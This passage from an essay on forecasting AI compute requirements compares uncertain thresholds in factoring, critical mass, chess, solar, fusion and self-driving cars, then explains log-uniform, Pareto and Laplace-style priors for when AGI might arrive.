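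For a billion samples, log N is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5. Ignoring constants, the old belief therefore overstated the required computation at that size by a factor of only about five, compared with a factor of more than ten million between the school method and the 2019 method. A mistaken belief about the minimum does little harm when the best known method is already close to an easily proved lower bound. That was the case here, because any method has to read all N samples.

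The proof's limits matter to anyone who wants a similar one for AI. It covers only exact answers from linear circuits, in which each operation multiplies two available values by chosen weights and adds the results. It doesn't carry over to multiplying whole numbers. Formulas like these also describe how the required computation grows, not how much a particular job needs. According to *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, the estimates behind the 2019 method take effect only for numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits, which no computer could ever store.

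### Finished parts and failed attempts

Progress so far can mislead a forecaster who has no proof because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, a single sub-question may carry nearly all the difficulty of the whole problem. Suppose a problem has ten parts, nine of which take 10 units of work each while the last takes 10,000. A team that has finished the first nine has done less than 1% of the work. If the parts come from different fields, the first nine give almost no information about the tenth.

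The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, seemed to be a problem of this sort. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody can predict when such an idea will come. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis that November with the company's AI model, Claude. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

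*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, by the economist Nicholas Wu (2026), studies someone who can keep working on an existing approach or pay to think of a new one. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never succeeds. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds more slowly on a hard problem. After a failure, the solver can't tell whether the approach was flawed or the problem was harder than expected.

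For example, suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds after one year on average if the problem is easy, and after ten if it is hard. After three years without success on one approach, the chance that it is flawed rises to 72%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 62%. If the solver then spends three years without success on each of four more approaches, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 93%. But the chance that the first approach is flawed falls to 60%, because the problem's difficulty is now a good explanation for that approach's failure.

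This is why Wu's ideal solver sometimes returns to an approach it had dropped, which would never make sense if the difficulty were known from the start. Neural networks have a somewhat similar history, in that researchers lost interest in them more than once before larger computers and datasets made them work. Wu gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an example of a problem where a developer may know neither the right architecture nor the scale at which it would succeed. The lack of AGI so far is therefore consistent both with a sound method run on too little compute and with a method that would fail at any scale.

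A long record of failure is even weaker evidence that a problem is hard if everyone tried similar approaches. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture stood for eight decades until an OpenAI model disproved it. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Thomas Bloom says that to find the answer, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving his construction into the theory of number fields, and know a specialised branch of that theory. Few people, if any, met all four conditions, so the decades of failure mostly showed how hard it was to solve the problem with the usual approaches.

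AI developers now try so many problems that they could in principle measure difficulty, but they publish mostly the successes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the model found all ten solutions with about $2,000 of computation. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that it had also failed on other major problems, but that the company hadn't spent much on each. Those problems might need anywhere from ten to a million times the budget.

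The October release has the same gap on a larger scale. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and its model solved 372, using computation equivalent to about three hours of a public model's reasoning for each. OpenAI didn't say which problems the model failed to solve. The three-hour average covers only the solved problems, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how much computation the other 3,600 or so would take.

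### Resources that replace one another only in part

So far D has been an amount of "resources", as though compute, data and researchers were interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt calls this a simplification. In practice each can partly replace the others, but how far is often unknown.

Suppose the speed of research depends equally on compute and staff, and a company acquires a thousand times more compute without hiring anybody. If computers can fully replace researchers, research goes about 500 times faster. If speed is proportional to the square root of compute times staff, a common assumption in economics, research goes about 32 times faster. If the two are strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of one-half), research speed at most doubles, no matter how much compute the company adds.

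In 1998, Hanson found that Moravec's model lacked a "production function" relating compute and other inputs to the system they produce. Without that function, the required compute, R, isn't a single number. A developer with better data or more capable researchers may need less compute to build the same system, and a developer short of either may fail even with much more. A forecaster who gives one value for R is therefore making assumptions about the other inputs, stated or not.

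### Factoring

The security of the RSA cipher depends on how hard it is to find two large prime numbers from their product. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message that the cipher's inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit product, later named RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read it. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁶) years.

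Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994. About 600 volunteers had lent them some 1,600 computers over eight months. The computation took roughly 5,000 MIPS-years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions. One MIPS-year is the work a machine does in a year at a million instructions a second.

Faster computers explain only part of the error. Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used a better factoring method, due to Richard Schroeppel, in their full paper in 1978. Their formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for a 129-digit number. At the speed they assumed, one operation per microsecond, this takes about 19,000 years, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less than the figure in Gardner's column. It is also roughly what the volunteers needed, though the match is looser than it looks because an operation on very long numbers takes many machine instructions.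 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman could estimate the cost fairly well once they had nearly the right method. The 1977 figure was an upper bound that many readers thought applied to every method.

The factoring of RSA-129 also shows that one computing resource can only partly replace another. Any number of volunteers could share the search for useful numerical relations. Combining these relations took another 45 hours on a single supercomputer, and more volunteers with desktop machines would not have shortened that step.

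Factoring one number showed how much computation that number took, but not how much larger ones would need. The best factoring methods in use lack a full proof. Alexander Levi's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* explains that the fast method works in practice, although mathematicians had not proved that it works for every number, and that Google announced an equally fast method with a proof in late 2026. The new method doesn't break real ciphers. Even a proved method gives only an upper bound on the computation needed, and nobody has shown that factoring has to be hard.

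Quantum computers may be able to factor large numbers with much less computation than ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer factor numbers quickly. Researchers have since estimated how many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, such a computer would need to break RSA-2048, a 617-digit key.

| Estimate | Qubits needed | Running time |
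|---|---|---|
| Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Iceberg Quantum, a startup, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Longer, at the smallest sizes |

All three estimates assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so better hardware doesn't explain the 200-fold fall. The fall came from better algorithms, better error correction and, in part, longer running times. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, so the 2025 design may have done little to reduce total qubit-hours, even though it made the machine far easier to build.

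Each of these figures describes a design that would be enough, so a better design can only lower the number. A forecaster who treats the latest estimate as the requirement should expect it to be too high. There may also be newer estimates that nobody has published. In December 2025, Aaronson warned in *My Christmas gift* that the people who make detailed estimates would at some point stop publishing them, and might already have stopped. He compared this to March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and passed the result only to the military.

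### The critical mass of uranium-235

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the reaction keeps going.

The critical mass calculation magnifies errors in its inputs. A nucleus's cross-section measures how likely a neutron is to hit it, expressed as a target area. If the cross-sections are half as large, a neutron travels twice as far before hitting a nucleus, so the critical radius doubles and the critical mass goes up eightfold. In 1940 nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure the cross-section for fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres for fission, roughly eight times too large.

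The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. The table compares this with estimates from the time.

| Estimate | Mass | Compared with 50 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 kg | About 80 times too low |
| US National Academy of Sciences committee, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | The range contains it |
| Robert Serber's lectures at Los Alamos, April 1943, simple theory | 200 kg | 4 times too high |
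| The same lectures, better theory | 60 kg | Slightly too high |
| Werner Heisenberg, August 1945 | About 1,000 kg | About 20 times too high |

The committee's range allowed for a heavy casing that reflects neutrons back, which lowers the mass needed. Heisenberg, a former leader of the German nuclear programme, made his estimate in British custody on the day he heard about Hiroshima. Frisch and Peierls had mainly lacked data, but Heisenberg's mistake was in the theory, and he produced a much better calculation about a week later without any new measurements.

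Physicists determined the critical mass in stages. As small samples of uranium-235 became available, they measured its cross-sections and the number of neutrons released per fission, and put these numbers into the theory. Then at Los Alamos a group under Frisch stacked up enriched uranium and counted neutrons. If a steady neutron source sits inside the stack, the chain reactions multiply its output by a factor M. As the stack approaches the critical mass, M grows without limit, so 1/M falls towards zero. By plotting 1/M against the mass and extending the line to zero, physicists could work out the critical mass while still safely below it.

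Even knowing the exact critical mass wasn't enough to estimate the cost of a bomb, because that also depended on how much it cost to produce each kilogram of uranium-235 or plutonium. Production was the most expensive sub-problem. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.9 billion, with more than four-fifths going to the plants that produced these materials and about 4% to Los Alamos, which designed the weapons.

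### Which of these routes exist for human-level AI

Mathematicians have nearly settled how many operations the Fourier transform requires because they could define both the task and the permitted operations exactly. Defining AGI as doing "virtually any cognitive task as well as a person" is less exact, and no one has listed all the ways a computer might learn to do this. As a result, no one is close to proving that AGI needs at least a certain number of FLOP. AI has made such lower bounds easier to prove, but only for precisely stated problems. There is no ordinary upper bound either, because that would require a method known to work. Researchers use arguments from brains and evolution to try to find a substitute for one.

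AI developers can run small experiments, and some of the quantities they measure change smoothly with compute. Physicists estimating the critical mass of uranium also had a theory that connected it to neutron counts. They knew that the chain reaction would sustain itself when 1/M, the inverse of neutron multiplication, reached zero. AI developers have no comparable theory, and no one has found a measurement on AI systems with a known value at which human-level ability must appear, so a forecaster who extends a line on a graph has to choose where to stop.

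The remaining way to find out how much compute a problem requires is to try to solve it, which is how the RSA-129 team learned how much compute factoring its number took. AI developers are already trying, with larger training runs every year. A run that produced transformative AI would give an upper bound on R, but too late to help with the forecast. A failed run gives a lower bound only for the methods the developer used. For example, the compute used to train Grok 4 is a lower bound for xAI's 2025 methods, but a developer with better methods might need less.

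## Other technologies: when a trend gave a date and when it did not

In 1986 David Levy, a British chess master, plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to the level of the world champion, which it reached in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, three years after the date Levy projected. People also used trends to predict dates for solar power, fusion and self-driving cars, with much more mixed results.

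### Chess

The Elo scale converts the gap between two chess players' ratings into an expected result. A player rated x points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the available points. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives just under 76% for a 200-point lead. Programs that play against people earn ratings on the same scale, so forecasters could look up the rating a program had to reach.

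That level hardly changed. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785, Kasparov's at 2851 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882, in 2014. A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows the best programs rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, about 46 points a year. At that pace, programs would gain the 97 points between Fischer and Carlsen in about two years.

Knowing the target was not enough to forecast a date without a measured trend. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. To meet that deadline, chess programs would have had to gain about 200 rating points a year.

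Many experts also doubted the trend once it was available. Phelps and Whitley's online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993) reports Levy's graph and a 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and strong chess players. The average answer was 2005, excluding those who said never. The median was about 2000, as close to the actual date as the graph's prediction. Levy answered 2014, twenty years after the date his own graph gave.

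Robert Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 but moved to 2010–2020 in the 1993 discussion. His program could not judge whether a lone advanced pawn was a strength or a weakness, and he thought deeper search wouldn't fix this. Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon had reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by playing versions of its program against each other. They expected the final improvements to require chess knowledge that faster machines couldn't replace. Deep Blue won four years after Hyatt's post, though the worry had been reasonable.

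The team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, made the opposite mistake. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues planned to make their machine 1,000 times faster. Each extra move of search, by either player, multiplied the number of positions by about six and had historically added about 200 rating points. A machine 1,000 times faster could therefore search log 1,000 / log 6, or 3.9, moves further ahead, which would add nearly 800 points. The team projected a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record, and a win "perhaps as soon as 1992".

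Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second in 1997, a fifth of the planned speed. By the same rule, it should have reached a rating of about 3200. Moravec charted it at only 2700 to 2750, and Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four players without ranking it above Kasparov. More computing was adding less playing strength than before. Regan notes that experiments with an earlier machine, Belle, had already found smaller gains from searching deeper than seven moves.

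Levy's method avoided this problem because he extrapolated ability directly. Ratings reflect both better programs and faster machines, and Christiano's comparison of old and new chess programs showed that both mattered a great deal.

Michael Hippke ran the experiments behind that comparison. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, and found that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised the year to 1997. Stockfish needed to examine roughly 100,000 positions a move to reach that level, while Deep Blue, at three minutes a move, examined about 36 billion. The two systems did different amounts of work on each position, but a threshold measured in positions searched would still have fallen by several orders of magnitude.

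The slowed-down Stockfish also shows that the return on computing falls as computing grows. When it examined about 8,500 positions a move, halving that number lowered its rating by 335 points. At 17 million positions, halving lowered it by only 14. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke gave the 2013 version of Stockfish more time until it matched the 2021 version. The older version needed about 32 times more compute to do so. Hardware accounted for 30–50% of the progress in those eight years, and better software for the rest.

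Even in chess, the date depended a little on the definition of surpassing the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. On the Swedish list, which tests programs on ordinary computers, the best program passed the best human rating in 2006. Levy's line was three years early by the match and twelve by the list.

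### Solar power

For solar power, the target was the price of electricity from other sources. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of a solar module fell from $256 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, and that after adjusting for inflation it fell by a factor of about 2,330. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10% a year.

Forecasters commonly use two laws to extend such trends. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put the Wright's law percentage at about 23% for solar modules. Getting a date from Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical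 Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies and found them almost equally accurate, because production had also grown exponentially. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error grew by about 2.5% for each year of the forecast, so the error itself grew faster than the forecast's length.

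Farmer and Lafond put themselves in the past and forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at each date. In their basic model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a steady drift plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock and a forecaster has m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The two are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

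The fall in solar module prices is one of the most famous trends in technology, but a forecast based on it still had a wide range. It gave about a 5% probability that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. The forecasting model is symmetrical, so it also implies about a 5% chance that those 17 years would bring at least as much progress as the trend would normally deliver in 34.

The central forecast for 2030, which assumed that prices would fall 10% a year, was about 14 cents a watt. Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt by the end of 2024, although American buyers paid two or three times as much. Other forecasts were also too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a comparison of expert judgements and cost models for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate how much costs would fall.

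The price solar had to match was known independently of any solar forecast, but it changed over time. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of coal had fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. If the price of solar falls 10% a year, it takes about ten years to fall by a factor of three. A forecaster could therefore be right about the price of solar and still be wrong by a decade about when it would become competitive.

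Solar did become competitive. In 2011 the US Department of Energy set a goal of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for large plants by 2020, and in 2017 it announced that the industry had reached it. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost for new large plants in 2024 at 4.3 cents, 41% below the cheapest fossil alternative. But solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity that year. Replacing other sources also takes storage, power lines and time to build, which module prices don't measure.

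Nuclear power appeared at about the same time, but its costs in the United States rose two- or threefold. Expert forecasts of those costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. For both technologies, a past trend would have been a better guide than the experts.

### Fusion

A fusion reactor must keep its fuel hot and dense enough for long enough to release more energy than heating the fuel takes. John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out the condition in 1955. Physicists often express it as the triple product of the plasma's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. With the easiest fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the plasma can heat itself at a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

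Fusion had a target fixed by physics, and researchers could measure their progress towards it. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles the densities, temperatures and confinement times achieved in experiments. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best magnetic machines raised the product of these three quantities, called the triple product, about 10,000-fold, a pace comparable to Moore's law. By then they were within a factor of ten of the target. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected them to reach it by about 2005.

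They had not reached it by 2026. The next step required a much larger machine, ITER, which has taken decades to fund and build. Its 2024 schedule has deuterium-tritium experiments starting in 2039.

Another kind of machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, did pass a related milestone. It compresses small fuel capsules with lasers. In December 2022 it produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in April 2025 it produced 8.6 from 2.08. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, now plot the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, called the scientific energy gain, against the date achieved. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the 2025 result returned only about 3% of the energy drawn, before any losses in turning heat into electricity.

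A commercial reactor also needs to fire or run almost continuously, make its own tritium, withstand years of neutron damage and produce power at a competitive price. Wurzel and Hsu call Lawson's condition only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. No plant was selling fusion electricity in 2026.

The forecast dates had passed long before. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, and warned that at the lowest level of funding there might never be one. Actual funding fell below even that level. Supporters of fusion can fairly say that nobody tested the plan's dates, since they were conditional on funding that never came. That doesn't help anyone who wanted to know when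 fusion would arrive, because the forecast depended on the budget as well as on physics.

### Self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report the cars' mileage and their disengagements, which are the times the driver or the software ends automated driving. Google's project, later renamed Waymo, reported one disengagement every 1,244 miles in 2015 and one every 29,945 miles in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement in five years, or 0.28 orders of magnitude a year.

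The date the trend gives for self-driving cars depends on how many miles there must be between failures. Americans have a police-reported crash about every 530,000 miles and a fatal injury about every 92 million. If the 2015 to 2020 trend continued, disengagements would become as rare as crashes in about 2025 and as rare as fatal injuries in about 2033. Neither comparison is well justified, because most disengagements would not have led to a crash.

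Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, when its cars were still well short of both levels. The next year its cars went only 7,965 miles between disengagements, as it expanded testing in San Francisco. That distance had depended on where the cars drove, how cautious the safety drivers were, and how good the software was.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one. If the human rate is p deaths per mile, the distance n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p, or 275 million miles. No company had driven enough in the 2010s to measure its death rate, so none could have extrapolated it.

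Companies announced dates anyway. Ford promised a fully autonomous taxi for 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Yet by early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads.

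Self-driving cars arrived in 2020 if a public service in one suburb counts, and by 2025 if the test is a lower rate of serious injuries in a few cities. They had not arrived by 2026 if the car must be able to go anywhere a person can drive, in any weather. Most of the forecasters never said which of these they meant, although the dates differ by years.

### When a threshold forecast is warranted

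These cases suggest four conditions for using a trend to date an event. The technology and its target should be measurable on the same scale, and the target should be set independently of the forecast. The trend should stay stable until it reaches the target, and reaching the target should be enough to produce the event.

| | Common scale | Independently fixed target | Stable trend up to the target | Nothing further required |
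|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, Elo ratings | Yes, to within about 100 points | Yes for ratings, less so for search speed | Yes |
| Solar power | Yes, cost per kilowatt-hour | Yes, but it moved | Yes, and faster than expected | Yes for cheap daytime power, no for replacing other sources |
| Fusion | Yes, triple product | Yes | No, progress stalled when the next machine became too expensive | No |
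| Self-driving cars | Only for crashes, which took years to measure | No | No, the rate changed with the city | No |

Four well-known cases are a small sample, and it is easier to see in hindsight whether a condition held. Farmer and Lafond's study of 53 technologies is better evidence that cost trends tend to continue, though long price records exist mainly for products that people kept buying. The study also provides little evidence about thresholds, because Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of what a technology will cost in a given year, not of what will happen when it reaches a certain cost.

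Human-level AI fails the first condition if the scale is effective compute. Nobody can look up a person's score in training FLOP the way Levy could look up Kasparov's rating, and estimating one requires a theory of how brains and AI systems compare. Measures of ability such as the time horizon are more like chess ratings because human performance helps define the scale, but they cover only some of what people do.

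The lack of an independent target is a bigger problem. A world chess champion existed before anyone forecast a computer's victory. For AGI, the forecaster usually has to choose both the definition and the score that counts as meeting it, much as forecasters did with self-driving cars. In the survey of AI researchers described earlier, changing the milestone moved the median date by almost 70 years.

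AI's trend looks more stable than fusion's did, because training compute has grown steadily since 2020. But a forecaster who doesn't know roughly how much compute is required can't tell whether the trend will last long enough to reach that amount. If Farmer and Lafond's formula applied to compute, uncertainty about the growth rate would matter more than future shocks for forecasts more than about six years ahead, because the data go back only six years. The cost of training has also been rising more than tenfold every two years, and fusion's trend stalled because of the cost of a single machine.

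If AGI means a system with certain abilities, a good enough measure of those abilities would show whether it had been achieved, as one did in chess. Reaching a compute threshold would not be enough to show this, because developers also need methods that turn the compute into ability. Transformative AI requires more than ability, because companies have to adopt the systems and reorganise work around them before the economy changes.

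Narrower forecasts about AI can meet all four conditions. If people and models take the same test, and the models' scores have risen steadily for years, a forecaster can reasonably extend the trend to the human score, as Levy did. This gives a date for matching people on that test. To turn it into a date for AGI, the forecaster needs a reason to think that a system with that score could also do everything else AGI requires.

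## Probability distributions for an unknown requirement

A forecaster who can't defend a single compute threshold can spread probability over many possible ones, for example by giving a 10% chance that human-level AI needs between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP. Each larger training run that fails to produce human-level AI then changes the probabilities of the remaining thresholds. Choosing the distribution is hard when even the order of magnitude of the requirement is unknown.

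### A flat distribution over orders of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt assumes that work on a problem achieves nothing until it reaches D, the amount of resources that solves it. If forecasters know very little about D, their probabilities should form a smooth, wide curve across several factors of ten. He approximates the curve with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between a lower end x and an upper end y the same probability. The chance that z resources are enough is then

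P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The chance of success is the share of the range, measured in factors of ten, that lies below z. Each doubling of z adds the same amount to that chance, so each additional FLOP adds less than the one before.

In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this pattern. If a field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about the same number of problems in each, then every doubling of the total work brings roughly the same benefit. The difficulty of a problem picked at random from such a field would be roughly log-uniform. But he assumes this even spread of difficulties, so the argument supports a log-uniform distribution only for fields that have that spread.

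Suppose developers have now used z FLOP without success, which rules out every value of D up to z. The forecaster removes that part of the distribution and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100%. For a larger amount z′, this gives

P(solved by z′, given failure up to z) = [ln(z′/x) − ln(z/x)] / [ln(y/x) − ln(z/x)] = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

The lower end x cancels out, so after a failure the forecast depends only on how much compute developers have tried and on the upper end.

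For example, suppose the required compute, D, lies between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP, a range chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, and each of the ten orders of magnitude has a 10% chance of containing it. If 10²⁹ FLOP turns out not to be enough, seven orders of magnitude remain, so the next one has a 1/7 chance. If the upper end is 10⁴⁶ instead, 17 remain and the next one has a 1/17 chance.

| Upper end (FLOP) | Chance that 10 times more compute is enough | Chance that 1,000 times more is enough | Median requirement (FLOP) |
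|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 33% | 100% | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10³⁶ | 14% | 43% | 3 × 10³² |
| 10⁴¹ | 8% | 25% | 10³⁵ |
| 10⁴⁶ | 6% | 18% | 3 × 10³⁷ |

Raising the upper end from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁶ cuts the chance assigned to the next factor of ten by more than half and multiplies the median requirement by 100,000. Lowering the lower end from 10²⁶ to 10¹⁶ changes nothing in the table. The forecaster has therefore mostly replaced a guess about the requirement with a guess about its maximum. Davidson writes in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), "If your end-point is arbitrary, your per-trial probability will be arbitrary."

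A fixed upper end also raises the estimated chance of success after every failure. In the first example, the chance for the next order of magnitude rises from 1/10 to 1/9 to 1/8, and reaches 1 at the last one. A sensible forecaster who had watched every run up to 10³⁵ FLOP fail would start to doubt the upper end instead.

If a method is known to work, the compute it uses sets a firm upper bound on D. The distribution has a spike at that bound, because D will equal it unless someone finds a method that uses less compute. For AI, forecasters have tried to derive an upper bound from the computation done by evolution.

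### A distribution without an upper end

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a Pareto distribution, which has no upper end. After failure up to z, the chance that even z′ will not be enough is

P(D > z′, given failure up to z) = (z/z′)^α

The shape parameter α sets how quickly the chance of continued failure shrinks. If α is 1, doubling the total effort has a 50% chance of success, no matter how much effort has already failed. If α is 0.5, the chance is 29%.

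The Pareto model still needs a value for its shape parameter, α, which nobody has measured. Cotton-Barratt points out that under both models the value of one more unit of resources falls roughly as 1/z, and that changing α has much the same effect as changing the upper end of the range. α has to be about 0.07 to match the 1/7 chance in the example above, and about 0.03 to match the 1/17 chance. He thinks people will find it easier to estimate a range than a shape parameter.

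One of Fallenstein and Mennen's three justifications for the Pareto distribution is dimensional analysis. If a forecaster knows only the effort spent so far, the chance of needing some larger effort can depend only on the ratio between the two. For consistency, the chance that a sixfold increase in effort brings no success must equal the chance for a twofold increase times the chance for a threefold one. Only a power of the ratio behaves like this. Another justification uses stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities are added and mostly have power-law tails.

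The third is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which the next part explains. Suppose success comes at a constant but unknown rate λ per year, and every value of λ is equally likely at the start. After T years of failure, the probability density of λ is T × e^(−λT). The chance of t more years without success is e^(−λt) for a known λ, and averaging this over the density gives

T / (T + t)

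This is the Pareto formula with α = 1 and time as the resource.

According to MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the model predicts when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, not when AGI will arrive. The notice compares this to predicting when a plane "will start taxiing to the runway" instead of when it takes off. This choice avoids a problem with the Pareto distribution, which always gives the event a real chance of happening in the next year. That would be absurd for AGI itself at a time when everyone can see that it is far off.

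With α = 1 and 57 years of research from 1956 to 2013, the formula gives a 34% chance of taxiing within 30 years. A catalogue summary of Fallenstein and Mennen's paper gives lower figures, 13% within 30 years and 20% for the period between 40 and 90 years ahead. The 13% and 20% can't come from the same Pareto curve. A constant yearly chance that added up to 13% over 30 years would give only 17% for the later period, and a Pareto model would give even less because its yearly chance falls over time. The summary's figures are therefore only a rough indication.

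The shape of the curve matters for planning, whatever those figures are. With α = 1 and 57 years of failure, the median wait is another 57 years, but the chance of success in the next ten years is 15%. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years puts that chance at about 1%. According to MIRI, the paper concludes that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution would suggest.

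By late 2026 AI had advanced enormously, but forecasters still disagreed about how much more compute or ability AGI would take, so it is doubtful that taxiing in this sense had begun. The model also depends on researchers seeing clearly how far away AGI is before it arrives. If they never do, they will have no separate warning.

### Laplace's rule and the first trial

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is the most detailed attempt to forecast from this kind of ignorance. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Every year this person learns how much research and compute went into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036. His definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

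A natural starting point is the rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years to 2036 was

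65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It drops to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

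He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial. If this first-trial probability is 1/N, then in his main version the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson prefers N = 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. Raising N from 2 to 300 has the same effect as adding 298 years of failed research before 1956.

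| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance by 2036, given failure to the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |

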